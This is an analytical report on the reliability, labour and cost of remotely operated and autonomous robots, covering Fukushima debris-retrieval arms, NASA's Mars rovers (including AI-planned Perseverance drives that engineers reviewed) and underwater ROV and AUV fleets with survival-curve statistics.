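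Before the 2017 mission, TEPCO estimated a dose rate of 650 sieverts an hour inside Unit 2. TEPCO (2026) gives much lower values for the vessel's interior, about 15 to 70 grays an hour in the area with the highest readings. Engineers measure the dose to a machine in grays, which for gamma rays are numerically about the same as sieverts. The main long-lived source, caesium-137, loses only about a fifth of its radioactivity in nine years, so decay alone cannot explain the difference. The earlier estimate may have been too high, or the two figures may be for different places.

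Even the lower dose rates are a problem for a long job. TEPCO irradiated the arm's replacement cameras to about 60,000 grays (*２号機 PCV内部調査・試験的取り出し作業の状況*, 2025). At 70 grays an hour, a camera would absorb that dose in 36 days. The cameras met their specification but could not tolerate the dose TEPCO expected over the whole job, so the manipulator will have to replace them along the way. TEPCO also plans longer working days, which should reduce the total time the arm spends inside.

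Hitachi has taken another approach by developing an arm for heavy work that uses as few circuit boards as possible and moves using fluid-driven actuators and springs (Okada and Adachi, 2023, *福島第一原子力発電所廃炉作業の進捗と遠隔装置類の実機適用状況*). Such an arm should survive more radiation, but its operators would still need some way to see.

### The people in the building

Robots reduced the time people spent near the reactors, but people were still needed there. Workers on site had to push pipes and adjust the telescopic device's position by hand. The robotic arm needs less of this work, and TEPCO planned to move its 30-tonne enclosure into the building by remote control. Workers still have to prepare the route, lay cables and do whatever the remote equipment cannot. After a sampling run, staff measure the debris in a sealed glovebox, pack it and send it to a laboratory.

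TEPCO's July report describes these tasks but does not say how many people carry them out. The dose limit gives a rough idea. In 2026 TEPCO measured about 4 millisieverts an hour on the second floor of the Unit 2 building, a rate at which a worker reaches the annual limit of 50 millisieverts in 12.5 hours. Keeping one person on that floor for a 2,000-hour working year would take 160 people. Real jobs there are much shorter, and shielding can lower the dose, but the limit on each worker's exposure is why a few minutes of manual adjustment can require a large and carefully rehearsed crew.

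Dose records leave out most of the labour that supported the arm, because workers spent years designing, testing and maintaining it in safe buildings in Britain and Japan.

### Where the delays came from

The first sample came out about three years later than TEPCO had planned. The pandemic caused the first postponement, to 2022. According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO then postponed the work to the second half of fiscal 2023, and its decommissioning chief, Akira Ono, attributed the delays to deposits near the entrance and the need to make the arm safer and easier to operate. The deposits would have obstructed any large arm, even a reliable one.

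Faults in the robots themselves caused more of the later delay. Engineers dealt with ageing parts, unsuitable cameras and a stuck brake during the twenty months between the end of the arm's replica tests and its entry into the reactor. These faults caused longer delays because the arm was a one-off design. A manufacturer of hundreds of arms would have had spare parts and a record of earlier brake failures, and could have sent another arm while engineers repaired the first.

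Caution also slowed the work, with good reason. A stuck arm could block the opening that TEPCO had spent years preparing, and a robot lost in the 2015 mission had already held up the next one. The misplaced pipes caused a delay of weeks because of limits on workers' radiation exposure, but exceeding those limits would have put the workers at risk. Regulation seems to have caused less delay. The telescopic device needed an official examination, but TEPCO and the news reports attribute the main postponements to the pandemic, the site and the equipment.

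A simpler job in the same building helps to show how much of the difficulty comes from the robots and how much from their surroundings. In June 2026, TEPCO began lifting intact fuel out of the Unit 2 storage pool with a remotely controlled crane. Radiation beside the pool reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, too high for people to stay long, according to Jiji Press in *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). By mid-August the crane had removed all 28 unused fuel assemblies and seven of the 587 spent ones, the Japan Times reported in *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026).

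An assembly for this type of reactor weighs roughly 300 kilograms, so the crane had moved about ten tonnes in eleven weeks. It handles objects of known shape in known positions, and its operators can repeat the same movements hundreds of times. Radiation around the pool is also thousands of times weaker than inside the containment vessel, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an orderly workplace. But it does show that remote operation alone does not explain why the debris trials were limited to a few tenths of a gram at a time.

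### The cost of a robot for one task

Most published cost figures are for the whole clean-up rather than individual robots. In 2013 Fitzpatrick put Japan's total bill at between $100 billion and $250 billion. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* that Japan's audit office had warned that decommissioning could cost considerably more than planned. Most of that money has nothing to do with robots, so dividing it by the amount of debris removed would give a misleading cost for robotic work.

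Time is a better measure of the effort the arm required. If it completes its half-year programme, it will have needed about a year and a half of preparation for each month in the reactor. Its development cost is all for a single machine, whereas the owner of an ordinary robot can spread that cost over many machines and years of work. TEPCO will also use much of the arm's data to design different equipment. METI, Japan's industry ministry, lists a gripper for heavier objects and a debris crusher among the possibilities for later stages.

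TEPCO does not expect to begin full-scale removal before 2037. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (Kim, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government and TEPCO were preparing a consortium to develop AI-controlled robots for the site, and that the industry ministry planned a related budget of about 400 billion yen. Candidates include drones, data-gathering robots and arms that cut and remove pipes. Better control software could help a robot navigate debris that no drawing shows, and might shorten rehearsals on replicas, but it would not have released the arm's brake or made its cameras last longer.

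## Mars rovers

NASA's Mars rovers work even further from help than the robots at Fukushima. Nobody can pull one back by a cable or replace a motor, yet they last for years. Opportunity landed in 2004 and kept driving until 2018, while its twin, Spirit, drove for five years before sand trapped it. Curiosity landed in 2012 and Perseverance in 2021. NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October 2026 Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world. Its odometer read 45.22 km, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

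The rovers last this long partly because NASA spends heavily on building them. A team on Earth also plans nearly everything the rovers do, studies each fault and changes the software to work around it.

### How a rover is run

A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover in real time. Staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rovers for NASA, instead send a plan and see the results hours later. A plan usually covers one Martian day, or sol, which is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. Weekend plans cover several sols.

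*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes how Curiosity's team plans the rover's work. Long-term planners set goals for the coming weeks or months, such as reaching a particular layer of rock. Other staff outline about a week of work and allocate the rover's time, energy and data transmission. The daily shift then checks the rover's condition and the results of the last plan, and writes and reviews the exact commands. Curiosity receives the plan in the Martian morning and reports back through spacecraft orbiting Mars.

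Specialists called rover planners prepare each drive. They study images from orbit and from the rover's cameras, then mark a route as a series of waypoints. They also draw zones that the rover must stay inside or avoid.

Perseverance can navigate between waypoints on its own using software called AutoNav. The software builds a three-dimensional map from pairs of camera images, estimates whether the rover would clear the ground on each possible path, and picks a safe one. Visual odometry tracks the rover's position by comparing images from before and after a short movement, which reveals slipping that a count of wheel turns would miss. Small position errors still build up over a long drive. As they grow, the software widens the areas it avoids, until it can't find a safe path and the drive ends.

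Fault protection is the software that stops a rover when something looks wrong. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues explain in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* that Curiosity compares its state with a set of limits eight times a second during a drive. These include limits on tilt, suspension angles and motor current, and rover planners adjust many of them for each drive after simulating the route. If a reading passes its limit, the rover stops and rejects further driving commands until the fault is cleared, usually by the team on Earth.

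People sometimes set these limits badly. On sol 2086, Curiosity stopped because of 65% slip, meaning its wheels turned almost three times as far as the rover moved. The team raised the limit to 90% and tried again on the next sol, but slip reached 98.7% and the rover made no progress because a steep rock was blocking a rear wheel. Two sols later, Curiosity backed up a metre and took another route. Fault protection had halted both attempts, so the misjudgement delayed the rover by only a few sols.

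Stopping to wait for instructions works well on Mars because a parked rover is usually safe. It blocks no traffic, and the nuclear generators on Curiosity and Perseverance supply power whether or not the rover moves. A delivery robot that waited a day in the middle of a road would be a hazard, and someone would have to fetch it.

### How far the rovers drive without help

Perseverance had driven about 30 km by September 2024, more than 90% of it autonomously, according to *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* by Verma, Maimone and colleagues. collectSPACE gives the same share for the 45 km the rover had covered by October 2026, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity, which had an early version of AutoNav.

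The 90% figure depends on a generous definition of autonomous driving. Perseverance covered 75% of the distance in a mode that detects hazards and steers around them. It covered another 15% in a mode that maps the ground but does not use the map to judge whether the path is safe. Even in the first mode, people had chosen the destination and the waypoints, so the 90% describes only the task of finding a path between those points.

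Autonomous driving used to be slow because a rover had to stop to plan after each short step. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can plan while driving. It averaged 92 metres an hour when avoiding hazards by itself and 83 metres an hour in the modes that do not check the ground ahead, so letting the rover steer does not slow it down.

Estimates of AutoNav's benefit depend on the comparison. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that Perseverance's improved navigation raised the average daily driving distance tenfold. The gain over whole missions is much smaller. Perseverance has averaged about 23 metres per sol since landing, compared with about 9 for Opportunity. Rovers spend many sols parked while they study rocks, and faster driving does not shorten those stops.

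Perseverance spends very little of its time driving. The driving times that Verma and colleagues list for each mode add up to 333 hours over 1,265 sols, or about 16 minutes per sol. At the same average speed, the whole 45 km would have taken roughly 500 hours, which a robot on Earth driving eight hours a day would reach in about two months. A rover's lifetime in years is therefore a poor guide to how long its wheels and motors would last in steady use, although they also have to survive extreme cold and dust.

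The count of Curiosity's interrupted drives is complete for its first seven years, to August 2019. In that time its team attempted 738 drives and the rover covered 21,318.5 metres. Fault protection prevented or cut short 116 of those drives (15.7%), an average of one interruption per 184 metres.

| Which stops are counted | Number | Distance per stop |
|---|---|---|
| All drives prevented or cut short | 116 | 184 m |
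| Only those the planners had not expected | 87 | 245 m |
| Only those caused by driving faults | 63 | 338 m |

Most of the expected stops occurred when a drive reached a set time of day, which is a normal way to end an autonomous drive. The unexpected stops, about one a month, are a better measure of how often Curiosity needed extra help. Many had nothing to do with driving. For example, an arm that was not folded away could prevent a drive from starting.

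The 63 driving faults usually required an intervention, but few were breakdowns. The most common causes were a suspension angle beyond its limit (13 cases) and excessive wheel slip (11). Only eight faults, or one per 2.7 km, involved a motor that stalled or drew too much current, and pushing against hard ground can stall a healthy motor.

Despite the interruptions, Curiosity covered 91.7% of the distance its planners had predicted for the 738 drives. The team cleared 81% of the fault states within a sol or two. The longest delay lasted 12 sols, as engineers investigated a computer memory problem.

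Another 16 planned drives were never attempted. In seven cases Curiosity did not receive the plan, once because of a power cut at a radio station near Madrid. The team withdrew six plans before sending them, and the rover was in a protective safe mode for the other three. Most of these drives would not appear in a count of the rover's own faults.

Distance per stop also understates how much people contribute. Curiosity's drives averaged only 28.9 metres, and people had to plan each one, even those that went perfectly. Its stops would be difficult to compare with Perseverance's, because Verma and colleagues count any interruption of a driving command as a "fault", including when an AutoNav drive uses all its allotted time.

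### Terrain that defeated the software

In March 2024, on sol 1096, Perseverance entered terrain that its navigation software, AutoNav, could not handle. Several drives ended because AutoNav found no safe path, and the terrain along the planned route was unlikely to get easier. For the next two months, human planners limited each drive to ground they could see was safe.

The 35 drives between sols 1096 and 1159 averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for Perseverance's 143 AutoNav drives. These averages are not a like-for-like comparison, because people took over when the ground was too difficult for AutoNav, whose average comes mostly from easier terrain. People were also limited by what the rover's cameras could see from its last stopping place. A fair test would use both methods on the same stretches, but AutoNav might have barely moved on this ground.

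AutoNav had failed partly because its settings were too cautious. A group of planners, analysts and the software's original developers reviewed past faults and found safety margins they could reduce. They let AutoNav plan routes with up to 20 degrees of tilt instead of 16, and cut the required clearance under the rover from 25 to 20 centimetres. They also proposed nine changes to the software itself, which had to wait for a later update.

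The rover's first two drives up towards the rim of Jezero Crater, in August 2024, stopped short, mainly because of the slope. Engineers ran thousands of simulations and then raised the planning limit to 24 degrees. AutoNav could then find paths, but four of the next five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because the wheels slipped too much on loose sand, a problem that software could do less to solve.

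Sand has caused the worst driving trouble on Mars. In 2005 Opportunity dug itself into a ripple of soft sand, and the team needed 39 sols to get it out. Engineers later wrote software that detects an unusual rise in average motor current, a sign that the wheels are sinking. On sol 672 a refined version on Curiosity detected such a rise, checked for slip and stopped the drive, and the rover was free after one sol.

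Spirit became stuck in May 2009, and eight months of attempts failed to free it, though a person at the site might have dug it out in an afternoon. One of its drive motors had already failed, so the rover was dragging a wheel that could not turn.

### Repairs by changed commands

Engineers cannot replace a worn part on Mars, but they can often change how the rover uses it, as Perseverance's steering trouble shows. Its steering motors had their first faults on sols 896, 897 and 899, after more than 20 km of driving. In the first two cases, mostly buried rocks kept the wheels from turning as far as the software had commanded. The faults affected different motors, which suggested that the ground had caused them.

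These stalls revealed a problem in the brakes. Perseverance has half as many brake-control circuits as Curiosity, so its brakes work in pairs. When one motor stalled, its brake could not close until the other motor in the pair had stopped. Meanwhile, tension in the stalled wheel spun its motor backwards, so the brake closed while the motor was still moving too fast.

Such a "hard-brake" can damage both the brake and the motor, so engineers allow each motor only five in its lifetime. The right rear steering motor had three within 156 sols, leaving two for the remaining 72% of the rover's expected driving. The team stopped all driving while it looked for a solution.

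Engineers changed nine settings so that the software would detect high current and slow the motor in a controlled way before it fully stalled. Perseverance resumed driving on sol 1066, two weeks after the halt. Later faults ended safely, although they would probably have caused hard-brakes under the old settings.

A related problem took longer to find. Data from sol 1108 showed a steering motor turning after its brake should have closed. Tests on a full-size copy of the rover at JPL confirmed that paired brakes sometimes closed late. Engineers only had to increase the waiting time from 110 to 250 milliseconds, but finding the new value required the second rover and people to run it. The new value reached Mars on sol 1213.

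On sol 490, after Curiosity had driven only 4.6 km of a planned 20, the team discovered holes and tears in its wheels serious enough to threaten the mission. Small, sharp rocks fixed in the ground were piercing the thin aluminium as the other wheels pushed or pulled each wheel over them.

The team first tried driving backwards, which had reduced the forces on the wheels in tests. On Mars, this made no difference to the rate of damage, because the rover had to turn around more often and turning also wears the wheels. Engineers then wrote software that adjusts each wheel's speed to suit the terrain. When one wheel climbs a rock, the others slow down so that they do not force it against the rock. The rover began using this software routinely in April 2017, more than three years after the damage was discovered.

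Rankin and colleagues found that the software reduced the damage but made drives take about 10% longer. By August 2019 the worst wheel had two broken treads, compared with the four expected by that distance from tests without the software. The team had also started choosing routes with fewer sharp rocks, which may account for some of the improvement.

Engineers used the same approach to get Curiosity drilling again. In December 2016 the motor that moved the drill bit forward became unreliable, so they left the bit extended and programmed the robotic arm to push the whole drill into the rock. In May 2018 the rover used this method to collect its first drilled sample in almost a year and a half.

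These repairs were possible because the rovers had spare capabilities. Curiosity's arm could take over from the drill motor, and its wheels already had separate motors whose speeds the software could vary. Curiosity also carries two main computers and has switched between them because of memory problems. Opportunity lost the ability to steer one front wheel early in its mission but drove for another 13 years with that wheel turned slightly inwards.

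Perseverance brought a small helicopter, Ingenuity, which made 72 flights totalling just under 130 minutes. In January 2024 it damaged its rotor blades while landing. Its computers and cameras still worked, but it could not fly again without a technician to fit new blades.

*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva et al., 2026) calls for future spacecraft to be far more adaptable through software, but acknowledges that this is often harder for functions that involve physical contact, such as moving and taking samples. Perseverance's first attempt to drill a core failed because the rock was unexpectedly brittle and crumbled to powder. New commands could not keep that rock intact, though the rover could try another and had sealed 28 sample tubes by September 2024.

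Engineers can often change a software setting within days, but new code may need months of testing and review. In July 2023, Perseverance's team first ran a program on Mars that was meant to let the rover find its own position on an orbital map. The software needed to use the results arrived in May 2024, but problems with tools on the ground then delayed a full demonstration for more than three months.

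### Routes planned by Claude

In December 2025 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, took over part of the rover planners' work by setting the waypoints for two Perseverance drives. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). JPL described these as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

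Claude planned the route on Earth before the commands were sent. It studied orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous path. JPL's engineers had first given it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language. AutoNav still helped Perseverance steer around obstacles between the waypoints.

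Before sending the plan to Mars, the engineers ran it through a virtual copy of the rover, verifying more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. They made minor changes, such as adjusting the waypoints in one narrow corridor where ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images Claude had used.

According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that this method will halve route-planning time. Anthropic has an interest in a favourable result, and two successful drives are too few to determine how often the model would make a dangerous mistake. However, the estimate is plausible for this part of the job, since checking a good route should take less time than drawing one.

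Halving the work of route planning would reduce total support labour by much less than half, because the team would still have to choose scientific targets, operate the arm, diagnose faults and check the rover's condition. Faster planning with Claude could also let the team fit in more drives, since a rover often has enough energy to work but no plan to follow.

### What waiting for Earth costs

Gaines and colleagues measured this lost time in three of Curiosity's scientific campaigns. Two explored small areas, Pahrump Hills and Marias Pass, and the third was mostly driving, along Artist's Drive. They classified each sol by how much it contributed to the campaign's goals, and estimated how many more hours the rover could have worked with its spare energy and idle time.

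| | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sols | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sols with substantial progress | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Sols limited by missing data after a drive | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Sols spent on unexpected extra drives | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Sols with work deferred or little planned | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Unused hours | 72 | 62 | 70 |

Curiosity made substantial progress on 35 of the 67 sols, or just over half. The unused time comes to about three hours per sol.

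Much of the loss came from the mismatch between Martian and Earth time. Curiosity's team needs images from the end of a drive to choose targets and plan the next move. Sometimes these images arrive too late for the staff to write a new plan before the rover's next morning. Unless people work through the night, the rover spends the following sol on tasks that do not need the new images. This affected seven of the nine planning shifts at Pahrump Hills, compared with four of 20 on Artist's Drive.

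Waiting was only one cause. Difficult ground made some of the extra drives necessary, and at Pahrump Hills the team gave up campaign time to observe a passing comet. The study also left out drilling campaigns, which follow a different pattern. It estimated unused hours from what the rover's energy and schedule would have allowed, but the team might not have found equally valuable work for every hour.

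Since then, JPL has reduced some of the waiting on Perseverance. Scheduling software on the rover, in use since October 2023, can start a task as soon as the previous one finishes instead of following a fixed timetable with generous margins. In its first year, the software added nearly 800 metres of driving. It also saves energy after a failure by cancelling the heating and computer time for tasks that can no longer go ahead. After two failed attempts to take a sample, the saved energy let the team fit a third attempt and a drive of more than 300 metres into one weekend plan.

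Better software on Earth has also saved time. Before the rover grinds the surface off a rock to study it, planners must check that the drill and instruments can reach the spot safely. A new program cut most of these checks from hours to seconds, so the job now usually takes two planning cycles instead of three.

Verma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the output of Perseverance's generator went unused in the scheduling software's first year, more than twice the energy the rover spent on driving. Some of this waste followed faults, but much of it came from cautious predictions of how much power each task would need.

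### People and money

Layoffs at JPL in February 2024 indicate how many people support Perseverance. The laboratory cut 570 jobs, including nine on the rover's robotic operations team, which plans driving, arm work and sampling. A tenth team member left within a week. Verma and colleagues say these ten departures reduced the team by 17.2%, which implies it had about 58 members before the layoffs.

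The count of 58 covers only the robotic operations team. It excludes most of the scientists and the other engineers who look after the rover, and the people who run the radio stations and orbiting spacecraft. But some of the 58 also worked on other projects.

If all 58 people worked full time, at 2,000 hours a year, they would supply 116,000 hours of labour a year. Perseverance drove for about 94 hours a year up to September 2024, so the team would have worked more than 1,200 hours for each hour of driving. This ratio overstates the labour needed for driving, because the same people also ran the arm, the drill and the helicopter. A fairer comparison counts every hour the rover spends on Mars, including those in sleep mode, and gives about 13 hours of the team's work for each one.

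The layoffs also showed how specialised this labour is. New members need two to 12 months of half-time training, and rover planners take the longest. Before the layoffs, someone left the team every six or seven weeks on average, so the team was already training replacements regularly.

JPL cancelled planning on the day of the layoffs but staffed every daily shift for the rest of the month. Longer-term work suffered more. The group that checks the arm's data had lost over a third of its members and at first had no time to work on new tools or investigate faults. The layoffs came two days after the brake problem halted driving, and the small group responsible for the rover's mechanisms lost a quarter of its core staff. Those who remained worked up to four times as many hours on the mission to finish the repair.

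NASA legally committed $90.3 million to Perseverance contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, up from $84.7 million the year before, according to The Planetary Society's *Mars Perseverance Rover (Mars 2020)*. These figures cover two awards. Curiosity has averaged about $62 million a year. Spirit and Opportunity together cost $335.8 million to operate over 15 years.

| Mission | Operating cost | Cost per Earth day |
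|---|---|---|
| Perseverance | $90.3 million in fiscal 2025 | $247,000 |
| Curiosity | about $62 million a year | $170,000 |
| Spirit and Opportunity | $335.8 million over 15 years | $61,000 for both |

The costs are not strictly comparable because they come from different periods and are not adjusted for inflation. Contract obligations also may not cover the same items as a mission budget. Spirit stopped working in 2010, so the money supported only one rover for more than half of the 15 years.

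All of these budgets pay for science as well as for keeping a rover running. Scientists choose the targets, operate the instruments and interpret the results, and the newer rovers carry more complicated equipment than Spirit and Opportunity did. Most of what NASA wants from Perseverance happens while it is parked, so dividing its $90.3 million by its 94 hours of driving a year, which gives almost $1 million per hour, would overstate the cost of driving. A company that only needed to move a load across the same ground could manage with a much smaller staff.

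Each sol that Curiosity spends waiting costs roughly $175,000, because most of the staff and equipment remain in place whether or not the rover works. By that measure, a tool that saves a few sols a year can pay for a lot of engineering.

Building a rover costs far more than running it for a year. NASA spent about $2.4 billion to build and launch Perseverance. That is nearly $1.2 million for each day from its landing to the distance record in October 2026, more than four times the daily operating cost. At the 2025 rate, the rover would have to work for about 27 years before its operating costs matched the cost of building and launching it.

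Some of that money buys reliability. Before Curiosity's launch, engineers ran one of its wheel motors for twice its rated life of 15,000 revolutions without a failure. After seven years on Mars, each drive motor had just passed 15,000 revolutions. Engineers also ran a copy of the hammering mechanism in Perseverance's drill for three times its expected use without a failure. Such tests cannot rule out every fault, and another copy of the mechanism broke during testing on Earth in November 2022.

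The copy of Perseverance at JPL needs upkeep too. A broken hammering mechanism left it without a working drill from late 2022. In the summer of 2024, engineers needed wheel and steering motors for tests to support future missions and had no spares, so they removed several from the copy. It could no longer drive, which threatened to delay testing of new software for the rover on Mars.

High reliability is worth the price on Mars because a replacement takes so long to arrive. According to Ono and colleagues, launch opportunities come every 26 months and the journey takes six to eight months. A robot's owner on Earth can usually send a mechanic within days, so accepting more breakdowns is often cheaper than building a machine that can go for years without repair.

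## Remotely operated and autonomous underwater vehicles

A pilot at the surface steers a remotely operated vehicle (ROV) through a cable that carries power and commands. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) runs on batteries and follows a programmed mission without a cable. Radio barely penetrates sea water, so a submerged AUV can exchange only small amounts of data with people.

ROVs usually work beneath a crew that can retrieve and repair them. AUVs may spend hours or months out of reach, and oceanographers have published detailed statistics on how often they fail or disappear. Together, records from both kinds of vehicle help separate the reliability of the machine from the work of the people around it.

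### How a work-class ROV operates

A work-class ROV is about the size of a small car and has thrusters, cameras, sonar and mechanical arms. Oil and gas companies use them to inspect pipelines, turn valves, and install or repair equipment on the seabed, often deeper than divers can go.

A winch and a lifting frame lower the ROV over the side of a ship or drilling rig. In deep water, it usually goes down in a cage on a heavy armoured cable, then moves out on a lighter tether. The cage absorbs most of the wave-driven ship movement that would otherwise jerk the vehicle around. The ship uses computer-controlled thrusters to stay above the work site without an anchor.

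Work with a remotely operated vehicle (ROV) often continues day and night, so a typical crew has six people in two 12-hour shifts. On each shift, one person flies the vehicle, another operates its arms and tools, and a third handles the winch and deck equipment. Most of them are technicians as well as pilots. Between dives they rinse off the salt, top up the hydraulic oil, check the cable and connectors, and replace worn parts. If something breaks during a dive, they bring the ROV up and repair it on deck.

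Many ROVs don't need a ship of their own because they work from drilling rigs, which have to be at the well anyway. Oceaneering, an American contractor that believes it has the world's largest work-class fleet, reports in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 that 64% of its fleet's use was in support of drilling. The other 36% was on vessels, and the cost of a support ship applies only to that share.

### What a day of work costs

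Oceaneering had 250 work-class ROVs at the end of 2025, the same number as in the previous two years. Customers hired them for 59,629 of 91,250 available days that year, or 65%. Revenue per hired day averaged $11,210, up 7% from $10,481 in 2024, according to Oceaneering's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). Oceaneering (2026) reported revenue of $11,894 per hired day in the second quarter of 2026, with 66% of the fleet's days hired.

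The day rate covers the ROV and its six-person crew. If each crew member costs $800 per day, including travel and benefits, the crew accounts for $4,800, leaving $6,410 for the vehicle, its spare parts, workshops, overheads and profit. Profit is a substantial part of this remainder, since the company's Subsea Robotics division, which also sells tooling and survey services, had an operating margin of 30% in 2025.

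A support ship adds its own crew, fuel and charter fee. Charter rates vary widely with the ship, the length of the contract and the market, so the table shows costs at three hypothetical rates. The table uses the 2025 average for the ROV and the assumed cost of its crew.

| Ship per day (assumed) | ROV | ROV crew | Total | Ship's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $6,410 | $4,800 | $36,210 | 69% |
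| $50,000 | $6,410 | $4,800 | $61,210 | 82% |
| $100,000 | $6,410 | $4,800 | $111,210 | 90% |

The ship costs more than the ROV and its crew combined if its rate exceeds $11,210 a day, which is very low for an ocean-going vessel that can hold its position over a deepwater site. If the ship costs $50,000 a day, eliminating the ROV crew would reduce the total by only 8%, while eliminating the ship would reduce it by 82%, before counting whatever replaced the ship. Sharing the ship between two ROVs would lower the ship's share of the total to 69%. On a drilling rig, the ROV crew accounts for 43% of the day rate, so saving pilots' time matters much more there.

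These costs also explain why operators keep technicians on board. With a ship that costs $50,000 a day, each lost hour costs about $2,550. Three technicians cost $2,400 per shift under the same assumptions, so they pay for themselves if they prevent one hour of delay.

### What 99% uptime means

Oceaneering reported 99% uptime for its ROVs in 2025, for the second year in a row and the seventh time in ten years. The rescue robots that Carlson and colleagues followed were available 54% of the time. But the ROVs' 99% uptime could reflect rare breakdowns or quick repairs by people nearby.

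If uptime is the share of hired hours in which the vehicle is fit to work, the availability formula gives the mean time between failures (MTBF) for any repair time. The last column of the table shows what would happen to the same ROV if nobody were on site and each repair had to wait five days for a ship.

| Time to repair on deck | MTBF implied by 99% uptime | Availability with a five-day wait |
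|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99 hours | 45% |
| 4 hours | 396 hours | 76% |
| 24 hours | 2,376 hours | 94% |

If crews usually fix faults within an hour, the ROV could break down every four days of hired time and still reach 99% availability, but it would be a poor candidate for work without a crew. If a typical repair takes a full day, the ROV must rarely break down to reach 99%.

Oceaneering notes that customers may pay a lower day rate while a breakdown interrupts the work, which gives the company a financial reason to have the crew repair the ROV quickly. The average vehicle also went unhired for 126 days in 2025, which left plenty of time for workshop repairs that would not reduce uptime on a customer's job. The 65% utilisation figure does not measure breakdowns, because the company counts days under maintenance or repair as available.

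The machines also appear to be durable. The company says scheduled maintenance does not take them out of service for long. It replaced 16 of its 250 vehicles in 2025, and at that pace an ROV would last about 16 years, although crews would replace many of its parts in that time. The 99% figure probably reflects both a mature design and constant upkeep by crews. The number and length of deck repairs would show how much each contributes.

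### How survival curves are built from mission logs

AUV operators need to know how likely a vehicle is to complete a mission of a given length. Dividing failures by missions is not enough, because a vehicle that returned as planned after 20 days provides no evidence about whether it would have lasted 60. Statisticians call such a mission "censored" because the vehicle had not failed when observation ended.

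The Kaplan-Meier method uses censored missions for as long as they lasted. At each failure, it multiplies the survival estimate so far by the fraction of vehicles still under observation that did not fail. Consider five invented missions:

| Day | Event | Vehicles still being observed | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One fails | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | One returns as planned | 4 | 80% |
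| 30 | One fails | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 40 | One returns as planned | 2 | 53% |
| 60 | The last returns as planned | 1 | 53% |

The estimated chance of lasting 60 days is 53%. Three of the five missions succeeded, but two of those three ended before day 60. Counting those two as if they had lasted 60 days would give 60%, which is too high, and leaving them out would give one in three, which is too low.

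The method assumes that a planned return is unrelated to the vehicle's condition. If operators recall vehicles early because they show signs of a fault, and record those missions as normal, the curve will be too high. The far end of the curve is also less certain, because few missions last that long.

Another approach is to fit a Weibull distribution to the data. This gives the chance of travelling a distance *x* without a fault as exp(−(*x* ÷ *a*)^*b*), where *a* is the distance by which 63% of vehicles would have had a fault. The risk per kilometre falls as the mission goes on if *b* is less than 1 and rises if *b* is greater than 1. If *b* equals 1, the risk is constant, as in the model used for the ground robots.

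### Autosub's first 240 missions

Autosub was a research AUV built at the Southampton Oceanography Centre in Britain. *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, 2001) analyses every mission from the vehicle's first trials in a dock in June 1996 to a scientific campaign in the Strait of Sicily in June 2000. Over those missions, the vehicle travelled 2,994 km and had 64 recorded faults.

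| Period | Missions | Distance | Faults | Distance per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to October 1996 | 55 | 34 km | 2 | 17 km |
| November 1996 to April 1997 | 33 | 199 km | 13 | 15 km |
| October to December 1997 | 34 | 242 km | 17 | 14 km |
| March 1998 to May 1999 | 57 | 616 km | 13 | 47 km |
| July to November 1999 | 37 | 1,034 km | 5 | 207 km |
| March to June 2000 | 24 | 869 km | 14 | 62 km |

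The distance travelled per fault rose about fifteenfold between late 1997 and late 1999. The team had repaired earlier faults, improved its checklists and introduced an automated system for launch and recovery. Some of this progress was lost in 2000, when a new recovery float caused several problems and the emergency system dropped its weights unnecessarily. An AUV that scientists keep modifying may never reach a stable failure rate.

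Human error was the most common type of fault, and most of these errors were routine operating mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues compared most of the problems to those of any complicated electrical and mechanical equipment at sea, including ROVs and instruments towed behind a ship. The software that made Autosub autonomous rarely caused faults, so better decision-making software would have prevented few of them.

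A Weibull curve fitted to all the missions had *a* = 404 km and *b* = 0.68, so the risk of a fault per kilometre fell with distance. A 150-km mission had a 40% chance of a fault. If the first 10 km passed without one, the chance for the rest fell to 35%. Following the AUV by ship for those 10 km, about 7% of the route, could therefore avoid about an eighth of the risk, if the crew noticed the fault and recalled the vehicle.

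The researchers concluded that the main risks, and most faults, occur around launch and recovery, but their count of serious faults only partly supports this. Of the 19 missions with a "high impact" fault, the fault occurred during deployment, pre-dive checks or the first dive in eight, and once the vehicle was under way in 11.

Autosub survived all 240 missions, but on the last one it hit an underwater cliff and became trapped beneath an overhang, and an ROV had to retrieve it. To estimate the risk of losing the vehicle under ice, Griffiths and colleagues searched the log for faults that would have caused its loss if it could not surface and nobody could reach it. They found such faults in seven missions, or 2.9%. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%.

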